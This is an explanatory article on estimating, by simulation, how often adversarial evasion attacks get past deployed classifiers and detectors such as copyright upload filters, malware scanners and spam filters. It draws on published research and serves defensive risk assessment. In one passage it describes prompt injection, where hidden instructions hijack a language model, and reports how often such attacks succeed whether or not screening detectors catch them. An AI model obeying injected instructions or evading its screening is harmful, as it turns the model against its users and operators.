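# Estimating by simulation how often evasion attacks succeed against deployed detectors

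## What is being estimated

An evasion attack is a change to an input that makes a trained classifier get that input wrong. The adversary makes the change while the classifier is in use, whereas a poisoning attack corrupts the training data. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, researchers had described evasion of spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce such inputs for neural networks. Anyone who runs a spam filter, a malware scanner or a content filter has reason to ask how often an adversary could get something past it unnoticed. The operator can't get this rate from the system's logs, because attacks that nobody noticed are not marked as attacks. The operator can instead estimate it by simulating many attacks and counting how many succeed.

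*Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (Klemenc and Trittenbach, 2023) uses the example of an upload filter. A platform runs a classifier that blocks copyrighted images. An uploader alters a copyrighted image until the filter lets it through. A human reviewer also looks at uploads and may notice the tampering. The uploader succeeds only if the filter passes the image and the reviewer sees nothing odd.

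*Adversarial attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (2019) reports that spending on YouTube's Content ID, a copyright filter, had passed $100 million by 2019. It also describes music altered with "sufficient perturbations" to get past both Content ID and AudioTag, a music recognition service. This shows that evasion is possible, but not how often it succeeds or whether a listener would notice the changes.

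The perturbation is the change the uploader makes, and its size depends on how distance is measured. For images, it is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel value, and benchmarks often allow 8 steps on a scale of 255. For files, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, count the bytes that change. They acknowledge that this count measures the difficulty of the attack more than its visibility. For example, edits inside an HTML comment don't change how the web page looks, however many there are.

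How much of the model the adversary can see also matters. An adversary with white-box access sees the model's internals and can calculate which pixels to change, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Even an uploader with an ordinary account can have white-box access, which is easy to overlook. Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika, a model that Gmail used to identify file types. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that ran in production, so anyone who downloaded it had white-box access.

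Monte Carlo simulation estimates a probability by running a random process many times and taking the share of runs in which the event occurs. Here the operator draws, say, 1,000 copyrighted images of the kind an uploader would want to post, alters each one as the uploader would, submits them to the filter, and shows the reviewer those that pass. If 135 get past both, the estimate is 13.5%. Klemenc and Trittenbach point out that adding random noise instead would underestimate what a competent adversary can achieve, because such an adversary searches for alterations that work.

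### Classifier and detector

The filter in this example is the classifier and the reviewer is the detector. Vendors sell classifiers as "malware detectors" or "deepfake detectors", but classifiers and detectors do different jobs and fail on different inputs. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a malware classifier that works alongside a second model, which ranks incoming files by how little they resemble the training data. A human analyst then inspects the most unusual files, 500 in most of the experiments. Altered malware evades this system only if the classifier labels it "benign" and the second model doesn't rank it among the files the analyst inspects. The attacker has to get past the second model even though it is meant to catch classifiers going out of date, not attacks.

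Sometimes one model both classifies the input and detects attacks. Suppose the filter has three outputs: copyrighted, not copyrighted, and a refusal to decide. "Fooled" and "not noticed" are then the same event, in which the model outputs "not copyrighted" for a copyrighted image. The adversary can also get more feedback, because anyone who can query the combined model learns from its output whether it has rejected the image, whereas an uploader can rarely test a draft on the human reviewer.

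The model can also reject unaltered images, so the definition of an error has to cover them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts any such rejection as an error. Under that definition, a model is robust on an image up to distance ε if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Without the condition on the original, a model that rejected every image would get a perfect score.

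Tramèr also proves that the option to refuse an input adds less robustness than one might expect. Any model with this option that is robust up to ε can be turned into a classifier without it that is equally robust up to ε/2. When the model rejects an input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of that input for one the model accepts, and uses the label the model gives there. This search is far too slow for a product, but the conversion is quite effective as a check on published claims. For 12 of 14 published detection defences, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. So if a simulation finds that almost nothing gets past a combined model, a weak simulated attack is a more likely explanation than a breakthrough.

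### The joint probability

The quantity of interest is the undetected success rate, and it splits into two factors:

P(success and not noticed) = P(success) × P(not noticed, given success)

This identity holds for any filter and any reviewer. (Klemenc and Trittenbach label the second factor "Probability of Detection" in their version of the equation, but the expression is the probability of *non*-detection.) Problems arise when people replace the second factor with something easier to measure. For example, one team measures how often altered images pass the filter, another measures how often reviewers overlook alterations in a general batch of altered images, and somebody multiplies the two averages.

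Suppose the uploader's software alters 1,000 images, half of them heavily and half lightly. Heavy alterations usually get past the filter but also draw the reviewer's attention, while light ones usually do neither. Suppose also that, within each half, passing the filter and escaping the reviewer are independent.

| Alteration | Images | Pass the filter | Reviewer would miss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
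| Heavy | 500 | 450 | 100 | 90 |
| Light | 500 | 50 | 450 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 550 | 135 |

The two averages are 50% and 55%, and their product is 27.5%, about twice the true rate of 13.5%. The reviewer misses only 135 (27%) of the 500 images that pass the filter, so the formula should use 27% in place of 55%. The error equals the covariance between the two events, here minus 14 percentage points.

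The product of the averages can also be too low. Some images are so close to the filter's decision boundary that a light alteration gets them through, while others are still caught after heavy editing. If the two pass rates in the table are swapped, so that 450 light alterations pass and only 50 heavy ones do, the true rate becomes 41.5%, but the product of the averages is still 27.5%. Someone who has only the averages cannot tell whether their product is too high or too low.

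Experiments have found the first pattern more than once. In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) report on attacks against an image classifier guarded by an anomaly test, which checks for inputs that are statistically unlike normal ones. As the attack gets stronger, it fools the classifier more often, but the anomaly test also catches more of the images. The share that both fool the classifier and pass the anomaly test peaks at about 13%. For an adversary who knows both the classifier and the anomaly test, the peak is about 25%, at a strength where nearly every image fools the classifier. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with malware. On one dataset, success against the classifier alone climbs from 77.7% to 100% as they relax the limit on the perturbation, while the rate of evading both the classifier and the drift detector can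 fall. Their explanation is that very large feature values resemble nothing in the training data, so the files that most reliably fool the classifier also look the strangest.

This does not always hold. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. An attack succeeds if the instructions hijack the model, and the detector is a separate program that screens the text. The attacks that the two production detectors missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, and those they caught succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. With rates this similar, multiplying averages would introduce little error, but one has to measure the conditional rate to know that.

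### Three rates that are easy to confuse

A simulation estimates how often the attack strategy programmed into it succeeds. A result of 30% means that this strategy succeeds on an estimated 30% of images. People regularly misread such a result as the success rate of the best strategy anyone could devise, or as the share of real attacks that get through.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an assumed attack strategy from the best one. Adversarial risk is the average, over inputs, of the harm done to the classifier by the most harmful altered version within the permitted distance. Surrogate risk is the same average for the versions a given attack finds. It can never be higher than the adversarial risk, because the attack chooses from the same set of permitted versions. Simulations therefore understate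 what the best adversary could do. Testing more images does not help, because the shortfall comes from the attack's search and not from the sample. Klemenc and Trittenbach's proof that their estimator is unbiased applies only to the strategy in the simulation.

The shortfall can be very large. When Uesato and colleagues re-tested published defences with stronger attacks, one defence's accuracy fell from 75% in its original evaluation to 0%, and another's fell from 75% to below 10%. A third defence, which relied on training the classifier on attacked images, started at 47% and barely changed. A reader could not have identified the sound defence from the original figures.

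When a classifier is protected by a detector, the attack that fools the classifier most often may not be the one that most often does so undetected. *TriScore* (2026) tests a detector that flags images unlike the training data, added to four image classifiers. An attack that ignored the detector fooled the classifier and evaded detection on 16% to 77% of images, depending on the classifier, while an attack that took the detector into account did both on 86% to 99%. The largest increase, from 16.3% to 99.3%, was on the classifier that had looked safest under the first attack. Even the higher figures are only lower bounds on the success rate of the best possible attack.

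How often attacks succeed in the world is a different question, because it depends on how many people try and what they try, and there is little evidence about it. In slides for a 2023 conference, the security researcher Giovanni Apruzzese reports searching a public database of AI incidents and finding none that stemmed from adversarial examples, the research term for inputs altered in this way. Apruzzese then turned to a security company with a working detector of phishing websites. In NIST's account of that research, 100 of 4,600 samples that the company's system had marked as uncertain were adversarial, and their makers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. That is about 2% of the uncertain cases, which is not a success rate because pages that fooled the system outright would not be among them.

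NIST also cites more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool the identity checks of ID.me, a face recognition service. This figure includes only attempts that the company detected, so it again leaves out those that succeeded unnoticed.

An attack's success rate in simulation can differ greatly from how often it is used in practice. Nasr and colleagues evaded Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes, but they also observe that real adversaries have very rarely done harm with gradient-based attacks, which rely on a model's internals. The usual explanation is that something easier nearly always works. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, assume that a designer cannot predict how many attacks will come or of what kind, so they treat simulation as a what-if analysis. It estimates how often an attack will work if an uploader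 tries it, but the likelihood of an uploader trying it has to be estimated from other evidence.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure any of these rates. It is the share of correct answers on data held out before deployment, and it predicts performance only if later inputs come from the same distribution. Biggio and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption, and an adversary deliberately violates it. A filter could classify 99 of 100 archived images correctly and still misclassify an altered copy of every one. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) makes the same point about high accuracy on clean data. Magika is a good example, since Gmail adopted it because it was more accurate than older tools on many important file types.

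### The false alarm rate

Any platform can cut its undetected success rate to zero by blocking every upload, but this also blocks every harmless image. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the system wrongly flags. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless images.

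A success rate therefore applies to a particular setting of the system. The *TriScore* figures are for a false alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a platform with a million harmless uploads a day would get 50,000 false alarms a day. If it can review only a thousand, it will have to set a much stricter threshold, and the detector will miss more attacks than the published figures suggest. Miller and colleagues complain that an extensive earlier benchmark of detection methods did not report false alarm rates consistently, which makes its results hard to use.

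Yang and colleagues instead fix the number of files the analyst inspects at 500. This is about 8% of the month's files in one dataset and 12% in the other, so the check is stricter in the second.

An attack's success rate also depends on the classifier's confidence threshold. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) covers models that locate objects in photographs and report an object only when their confidence passes a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false reports but makes evasion easier, because the adversary doesn't have to lower the model's confidence as far. For one model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the attack success rate from 34.7% to 68.6%. For another, raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the success rate from 3.6% to 77.4%.

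## Stating the assumptions about the adversary

Anyone who simulates an adversary has to decide what that adversary wants, knows and can do. Researchers who tested classifiers under attack used to make these decisions separately for each application, with ad hoc procedures that were hard to reuse. Biggio and colleagues proposed a general framework in which the designer states the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability, assumes the adversary acts rationally, and works out the best attack strategy under those assumptions. The designer then puts the resulting attacks into a test set and measures the classifier's performance on it.

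### Goal, knowledge and capability

The adversary's goal is a quantity to maximise or minimise. In an evasion attack, the adversary usually wants the classifier to accept malicious inputs. The goal can be targeted, as when an uploader wants to get one particular still from a film onto the platform, or indiscriminate, as when a spammer wants as many messages as possible to arrive.

Small differences in the adversary's goal lead to different attacks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, point out that an adversary who stops as soon as the classifier's score crosses the threshold is easy to defeat, because the operator can make the threshold slightly stricter. They therefore simulate an adversary who pushes the score as far to the legitimate side as possible. For the upload filter, Klemenc and Trittenbach instead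 assume an uploader who can't test drafts on the reviewer, guesses that small changes are harder to notice, and submits the smallest change that passes the filter. Pushing the score further would give the reviewer more to notice, but keeping the change small makes the attack more likely to fail if the operator tightens the filter.

Biggio and colleagues divide knowledge into five components and capability into four. For the upload filter, a designer might fill them in like this:

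| | Component | Possible assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Training data | Unknown |
| | Features the classifier uses | Pixel values |
| | Learning algorithm and type of decision function | A neural network for images |
| | Parameters of the trained classifier | Unknown, unless the operator has published the model |
| | Feedback from the classifier | Whether the filter blocked each upload |
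| Capability | Influence on training data or only on inputs during use | Only inputs during use |
| | Effect on how common each class is | None |
| | Which inputs of each class the adversary controls | The uploader's own copyrighted images |
| | Which features the adversary can change, and how far | Any pixel, if the picture stays worth looking at |

The last row excludes attacks that defeat their own purpose, such as altering malware so that it no longer runs. The attack strategy follows from these assumptions and specifies whether the adversary changes the mix of classes, what fraction of each class it manipulates, and how it changes the features.

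### Building the attacked test set

To turn the strategy into test data, Biggio and colleagues describe each input with three variables. *Y* is its class, legitimate or malicious. *A* records whether the adversary has manipulated it, and *X* stands for its features. The joint distribution is

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) × p(A | Y) × p(X | Y, A)

To build each test input, the designer draws a class from p(Y), draws from p(A | Y) whether the input is manipulated, and then draws an input from the matching pool. The pools of unmanipulated inputs come from the original data, on the assumption that the attack does not change them. There is rarely a formula for the manipulated inputs, so the designer runs the attack on real malicious samples and draws from the results with replacement. If the attack changes each sample in one fixed way, 500 malicious samples give at most 500 distinct attacks, and drawing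 10,000 test inputs from them adds no information about the attack.

The first two factors affect the system's overall error rate but not the attack success rate, which concerns only manipulated malicious inputs. Suppose that 13.5% of altered copyrighted images get past the filter and the reviewer, along with 2% of unaltered ones. If a tenth of the people who upload copyrighted images alter them, 3.15% of all copyrighted images get through, compared with 13.5% if everyone does. The simulation provides the 13.5% success rate, but the share of uploaders who alter their images has to be estimated separately.

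One of the framework's three applications is an identity check that combines a face score and a fingerprint score. Biggio and colleagues assumed an impostor who knows whom to impersonate and which traits the system uses, but doesn't know the decision rule and gets no feedback. The impostor can fake one trait, although many people believed that fooling such a system required faking both. They also assumed the fake is perfect, meaning it gets the same score as the genuine user's face or finger. This assumption let them simulate the attack without making any fake fingers, by replacing one of an impostor's two scores with a genuine user's score.

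Biggio and colleagues used data from 517 users, with 517 genuine score pairs and 266,772 impostor pairs, and kept a fifth for testing. At a setting that accepts 90% of genuine users, the system normally accepts 0.1% of impostors. A perfect fake face raises this to 10%, and a perfect fake fingerprint raises it to about 70%, so an impostor may need only one good fake. However, the 70% depends heavily on assuming a perfect fake, which Biggio and colleagues concede may be too pessimistic. The experiment does not show how well an impostor with a mediocre fake would do. Keeping the decision rule secret gives no protection here, because the impostor never uses the rule.

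### Which inputs to start from

The adversary chooses what to submit, so the simulation should sample from what an adversary would submit rather than from everything the platform receives. A sample of everything would include images such as holiday photos, which nobody needs to alter to get past a copyright filter. Klemenc and Trittenbach sample copyrighted images, which the uploader wants to get through, and use only those that the filter blocks before any alteration. Otherwise the success rate would include images that the filter would have missed anyway.

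An average over these images can still be misleading, because some are much easier to get through than others. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 copyrighted images get past both filter and reviewer 90% of the time, and the other 900 only 5% of the time. The average is again 13.5%. An uploader who needs one particular image from the 900 has a 5% chance, while one who will accept any image and can tell which are easy has a 90% chance. Even if the second uploader has only ten random images to choose from, at least one will be easy about 65% of the time, which gives a success rate of about 60%.

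An uploader with a copy of the filter can easily run the attack on every image and submit the one that needs the smallest change. Klemenc and Trittenbach's attack strategy finds the smallest change to a given image, but it doesn't select the image. Their estimate therefore suits an uploader whose choice of image is unrelated to how small a change it needs, and is too low for one who can pick the easiest image. The fingerprint experiment has the same limitation, because each simulated impostor imitates a random client rather than the easiest one to imitate.

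The choice of test cases can also hide differences between defences. In *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022) simulated a car approaching stop signs that an adversary had tilted, moved and covered with a misleading pattern. They compared a defence that cross-checks several sensors with a dummy defence that never raises an alarm. The two got similar scores on some of the altered signs, so a fixed test set of those signs would not have distinguished the working defence from the dummy. They argue that testers should search for attacks against each defence separately. They also object to treating successful attacks as rare corner cases, because an adversary who has found one can use it deliberately.

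### When the defender doesn't know what the adversary wants

The framework above requires a definite goal for the attacker, but a defender usually has only a rough idea of what attackers want or believe. Adversarial risk analysis (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) includes this uncertainty in the simulation. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) applies it to spam filters.

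They start with the spammer's decision. For each possible change *a* to a message, the spammer's expected utility is

p(a) × u(caught, a) + (1 − p(a)) × u(through, a)

Here p(a) is the spammer's estimate of the probability that the filter flags the changed message. The two utilities include the cost of making the change. The spammer picks the change with the highest expected utility. The defender doesn't know the utilities or p(a), so the defender puts a probability distribution on each, draws a set of values, and finds the spammer's best change for those values. After, say, 1,000 draws, the defender's probability that the spammer will use a particular change is the share of draws in which that change was best.

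The heavy and light alterations from the first section show how this affects a success rate. Of the heavily altered images, 18% got past both the filter and the reviewer, and another 72% passed the filter but the reviewer would have noticed them. For lightly altered images, the figures were 9% and 1%. Suppose the uploader gains 1 when an image gets past both, loses *L* when the reviewer notices an alteration, perhaps because the platform suspends the account, and loses nothing when the filter blocks an image. The expected value to the uploader is then 0.18 − 0.72*L* for a heavy alteration and 0.09 − 0.01*L* for a light one, so the uploader prefers the heavy one only if *L* is below about 0.13. If the defender considers every value of *L* from 0 to 0.5 equally likely, the uploader chooses the heavy alteration in about a quarter of the draws, and the expected undetected success rate is about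 11%. A fuller analysis would also sample the uploader's beliefs about the filter and the reviewer.

A defender who assumes the worst case would report 18%. This requires no opinion about *L*, and the figure is safe as long as the list of attacks is complete. But the figure is much too high if most uploaders are afraid of losing their accounts.

Game theory usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's payoffs and beliefs. The defender would then know *L* and could predict the uploader's choice with certainty. At *L* = 0.12 the defender would predict a heavy alteration that succeeds 18% of the time, and at *L* = 0.14 a light one that succeeds 9% of the time. A slight error about the uploader's motives can therefore double or halve the estimate. Naveiro and colleagues consider common knowledge unrealistic in security, where each side has good reason to hide its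 aims from the other. The assumption does spare the defender from inventing probability distributions, and it works well when the adversary behaves as expected.

The spam experiment supports both points. It used 4,601 emails described by 54 words, and a spammer could add at most one word to a message. Under attack, an ordinary filter classified 76.1% of emails correctly and missed half of the spam. A filter that used adversarial risk analysis classified 91.9% correctly and missed 17.7% of the spam. This comparison favors adversarial risk analysis, because the simulated spammers had exactly the average preferences that the defender had assumed. Naveiro and colleagues therefore varied the spammers' beliefs about the filter. When these beliefs stayed close to the defender's guess, the game-theoretic filter did about as well as the adversarial risk analysis filter, and better than a version of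 the latter that assumed too much uncertainty. The game-theoretic filter got worse when the beliefs were further from the guess, while the adversarial risk analysis filter kept an accuracy above 87%.

The experiments did not test what happens when a spammer uses an attack that isn't on the defender's list. The defender gives any such attack a probability of zero, however uncertain they are about everything else. A complete list is often impractical. With 54 words that a spammer can add or remove, there are 2^54 possible manipulations of a message, so the experiments allow only one or two added words.

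The distributions are also hard to justify. The spammer's p(a) depends on how the filter works, which depends on what the filter's designer expects of spammers, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues end this regress by centring their guess on the filter's probability that the message is spam. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), which plans convoy routes through a city with insurgents, uses level-k thinking, where each side reasons a fixed number of steps ahead.

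Real attackers may not calculate expected utilities. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025) argues that an intruder in an unfamiliar network often has no reliable probabilities. A simulation can allow for this by making attackers more likely to choose better options, but not certain to. *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024) does this, and also suggests taking the highest risk over a set of plausible attackers, a compromise between a single worst case and a full probability distribution.

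Data on attackers would help more than a better model of their reasoning, and a small amount exists. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers attackers' preferences from logs of their actions, and the results agreed with what the researchers already knew about the attacks. But the attacks were network intrusions, one with only seven recorded actions, and it's unclear how much they reveal about people who alter images.

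### From success rate to expected loss

A success rate doesn't tell the operator how much money is at stake. For that, the operator needs two more numbers:

expected loss per year = attempts per year × undetected success rate × average damage per success

Klemenc and Trittenbach define operational risk as the probability of damage times its size. They treat the size as constant and have no separate term for the number of attempts. Their definition is enough to rank models that would face the same attackers, but not to decide whether a better model is worth its price.

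With 10,000 attempts a year, a success rate of 13.5% and damage of $50 per image, the expected annual loss is $67,500. A simulation with 1,000 images narrows the success rate to between about 11% and 16%, but the operator may be far less sure about the number of attempts and the damage per image. If the attempts could range from 1,000 to 100,000 and the damage from $10 to $250, the expected loss lies between $1,350 and about $3.4 million. Simulating more images would barely narrow this range.

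The operator can't read the number of attempts from the logs either, and that number changes with the success rate, since a method that works attracts imitators. *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues, 2020) weights each scenario by its likelihood and argues that a worst-case measure is unsuitable for general risk assessment because it ignores how often each perturbation occurs. But the paper simply assumes a likelihood of 0.1% for an attack on a street sign.

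They also leave the damage function out of scope, although they explain why it matters. A vision system that misses a pedestrian on the road does more harm than one that misses a pedestrian somewhere the car can't go. According to *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020), a company's damage figure would have to include immediate effects, such as damaged infrastructure and lost reputation, and longer-term costs, such as repairs, lawsuits, departing customers and a lower market value. It is difficult to attribute a share of the longer-term costs to one altered input.

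Multiplying averages can give the wrong loss even when each average is accurate. If uploaders put more effort into valuable films, attacks will succeed most often where they do the most damage, and the formula will understate the loss unless the operator averages the damage over successful attacks only. Averaging it over all attacks is the same mistake as multiplying the average pass rate by the average chance that the reviewer misses an alteration.

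An audit can at least put an upper bound on the number of attempts. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) recommends that companies check a random sample of predictions by carefully labelling them by hand. If 3,000 random uploads contain no attack, and the auditors would have recognised one, the share of attacks is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. On a platform with a million uploads a day, that still allows up to 1,000 attacks a day.

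### How strong an adversary to assume

Raff and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that most companies don't need robust models (models trained to resist attacks). These are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs and can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train. In their simplified model, every attack succeeds against the ordinary classifier, while the robust one makes errors on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If the ordinary classifier is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors are equally harmful, the robust one does at least as well overall only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. This ignores the extra computation needed for training.

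Raff and colleagues acknowledge that errors on attacks can cost far more than ordinary ones. A borrower who got a loan by mistake may return the money, but a fraudster may have moved it abroad. Their equation gives the following break-even accuracies for the robust model:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack errors cost 10 times as much | Attack errors cost 100 times as much |
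|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.05% | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| 0.01% | 94.99% | 94.91% | 94.06% |

The recommendation therefore depends on how frequent and costly attacks are. Raff and colleagues set these values for each type of attack by their own judgment. They put the probability of a white-box evasion attack at about zero.

Their reason is that the "lab" threat models of academic research give the adversary more than real adversaries have. Someone who has broken into a company and stolen its model can usually do harm in an easier way. For example, editing a patient's medical record to change the diagnosis is simpler than altering the scan so that a classifier misreads it. They also cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full access. They reviewed eight publicised cases and found that ordinary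 security measures would have dealt with most of them. In one, fraudsters used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past a Chinese government face recognition system and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that in-person registration and cryptographic keys would have prevented this better than a robust model.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues had defended the stronger assumption a decade earlier. They concede that assuming perfect knowledge may be too pessimistic, but it gives a lower bound on how well the classifier will perform under attack. Testing against a poorly informed adversary makes the classifier look more secure, but the result holds only as long as the secrets are kept, and they warn that relying on unjustified secrets can be catastrophic. Keeping the model secret may not help much, since they also found that an adversary can train a substitute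 classifier and use it to prepare attacks that reliably evade the real one.

Some of Raff and colleagues' own evidence supports this. The antivirus company Cylance shipped its product to home users, so anyone could take it apart, find strings that it associated with harmless files, and add them to malware. Raff and colleagues accept that robust methods were among the few workable remedies in that case. White-box access to Magika, Gmail's file classifier, also required no break-in. Raff and colleagues recommend that banks, governments and suppliers of models to other companies take strong attackers seriously. They expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest option elsewhere too, as companies improve their other defences.

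Raff and colleagues make a good case that many companies should spend their money on something other than robust training. Their argument is less of a reason to simulate only a weak adversary, because it is mostly about how often strong attacks happen, while a simulation estimates how often they work. The operator can run the simulation once with access to the model and once without, then weight the two success rates by the probability that the attacker has that access. If attacks succeed 100% of the time with the model and 33% without it, and there is a 5% chance that the attacker has it, the overall success rate is about 36%. If the model is already public, the rate is 100%.

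## Sampling inputs and running the attacks

Once the operator has settled on an adversary, the simulation itself is a short program. It takes a sample of inputs, the classifier, a set of attacks, the detector and a distance for measuring perturbations. For the upload filter, the algorithm that Klemenc and Trittenbach give works like this:

1. Set a counter to zero.
2. Take the next copyrighted image from the sample.
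3. Run every attack in the set on it. Each attack returns an altered version.
4. Throw away the versions that the filter still blocks.
5. Keep the remaining version with the smallest perturbation. If none remains, the adversary has failed on this image, so go back to step 2.
6. Show the version to the reviewer, add one to the counter if the reviewer notices nothing, and go back to step 2.
7. After the last image, divide the counter by the number of images in the sample.

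Steps 3 to 5 make up the attack strategy. Klemenc and Trittenbach define it as a function that turns each original image into the version the adversary submits, or returns the original if no attack worked.

Here is a run on five images, with each perturbation measured as the largest change to any pixel value:

| Image | Smallest perturbation that passes the filter | Does the reviewer notice? | Counter |
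|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/255 | No | 1 |
| 2 | 2/255 | No | 2 |
| 3 | 4/255 | No | 3 |
| 4 | 8/255 | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | None found | Nothing to show | 3 |

The attack success rate is 4/5, and the reviewer misses three of the four successful attacks, so the estimated undetected success rate is 3/5, or 60%. The fifth image, where the attack failed, has to stay in the denominator. Without it the result would be 3/4, which is only the reviewer's miss rate.

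An implementation also needs to clear the stored altered image before starting on a new one, because the published pseudocode resets only the smallest distance. If the fifth image came directly after the third, a literal implementation would find no successful attack on the fifth, but it would still have the third image's altered version in memory and would count it a second time, giving a result of 4/5.

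Klemenc and Trittenbach ran three attacks at eight size limits each on 200 images, which makes 4,800 runs per classifier. A reviewer would have to inspect at most 200 images, but people are much slower than computers, and a new classifier or attack produces new images to inspect. Klemenc and Trittenbach therefore propose replacing the reviewer with a miss probability function, which estimates how likely a reviewer is to overlook a perturbation of a given size.

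### Random noise and directed search

It would be simpler to skip the attacks and add random noise to each image a few thousand times. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain why this fails. An image made of *n* numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and the classifier's decision boundary is a surface in that space. Suppose the surface is flat near the image and its shortest distance from the image is ε. An adversary who knows the right direction needs a step of length ε. A tester who doesn't know it draws random perturbations from a ball of radius δ around the image, where δ is at least ε. The probability that one of these crosses the boundary is at most

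½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

This bound shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. The small colour images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, have *n* = 3,072. If the tester allows perturbations twice as long as the adversary needs, the bound is below 10^−192. At ten times the length, it is about one in ten million.

The reason is that in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of the boundary. A random step of length δ typically moves the image only about δ/√n towards the boundary or away from it, so for CIFAR-10 the step has to be about 55 times as long as the adversary's. An attack that uses gradients avoids this problem because the gradient shows how the classifier's error changes with each pixel. In the simplest model that Sutton and colleagues study, the gradient points straight at the boundary.

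They also tested real networks by splitting CIFAR-10 into two-class tasks and training a network on each. A gradient attack fooled these networks on 90% of test images. The researchers then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image. Perturbations up to twice as long as the successful attack caused an error on 0.17% of these images, rising to 2.6% at up to five times the length and 41% at up to ten times. For ResNet50, a network that sorts larger photographs into 1,000 classes, gradient attacks worked on 94% of images, while random perturbations up to ten times as long worked on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images.

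These rates are far above the theoretical bound. With 2,000 draws at ten times the length, the formula gives errors on at most 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, but the observed rate was 41%. Evidently, either real boundaries are not flat at that scale or the gradient attack had not found the shortest path to the boundary. The formula correctly predicts that noise does worse than a directed search, but it does not accurately predict the size of the difference.

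The argument also depends on a gap between typical inputs and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which this gap vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, so random noise does find errors. Such a classifier would be useless anyway, because small accidental changes would cause it to make mistakes. When a classifier works well in ordinary use, random testing misses the weakness because of the gap. Methods for sampling rare events need fewer draws, but when applied to noise they still estimate how often accidental changes cause errors.

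### The quality of the attacks

Even a directed search may not find the smallest successful perturbation. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) point out in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* that the size of the perturbation an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum. A poor search therefore misses some successes, and in others the reviewer sees larger changes than necessary.

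*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this matters. It compares 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, allowing each up to 2,000 passes through the model per image. An attack would score 100% if it always matched the smallest perturbation found by any of the tested attacks, but none did. On CIFAR-10, with perturbation size measured as the largest pixel change, the best attack scored 97.6% and the Foolbox library's version of DeepFool scored 46.8%. Klemenc and Trittenbach used Foolbox's DeepFool, but this probably did little harm because they also ran two versions of a stronger attack and kept the smallest perturbation for each image.

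That stronger attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the classifier's error while staying within a size limit. Its success rate also depends on the implementation. APGD, a version that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% on one CIFAR-10 test with its original code and about 26% with the ART library's code. The ART version restarted from five random points instead of one and used up its allowed passes. On larger photographs, the original code scored only 39.1%, while a third library's version scored 97%. Those two used different formulas for the error that the attack tries to increase. An operator who reports a success rate therefore has to report the attack, library and settings.

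Some attacks also continue after they succeed. Siedel and colleagues found that ART's versions of PGD continue until they use the whole size limit. With a limit of 8/255, the operator in the five-image example would record all four successes at 8/255. If the reviewer noticed every change of that size, the estimate would fall from 3/5 to zero. Running each attack at several limits, as Klemenc and Trittenbach did, largely avoids this problem.

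Siedel and colleagues get tighter results by moving in steps much finer than 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. For a classifier with no special protection, the smallest perturbations they found averaged about 1.3/255. An uploader can't save a change of 1.3/255 in such a file, and rounding it to a whole multiple of 1/255 may undo the attack. The operator should therefore save and reload each altered image before testing it on the filter.

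### When the smallest change is not the least visible

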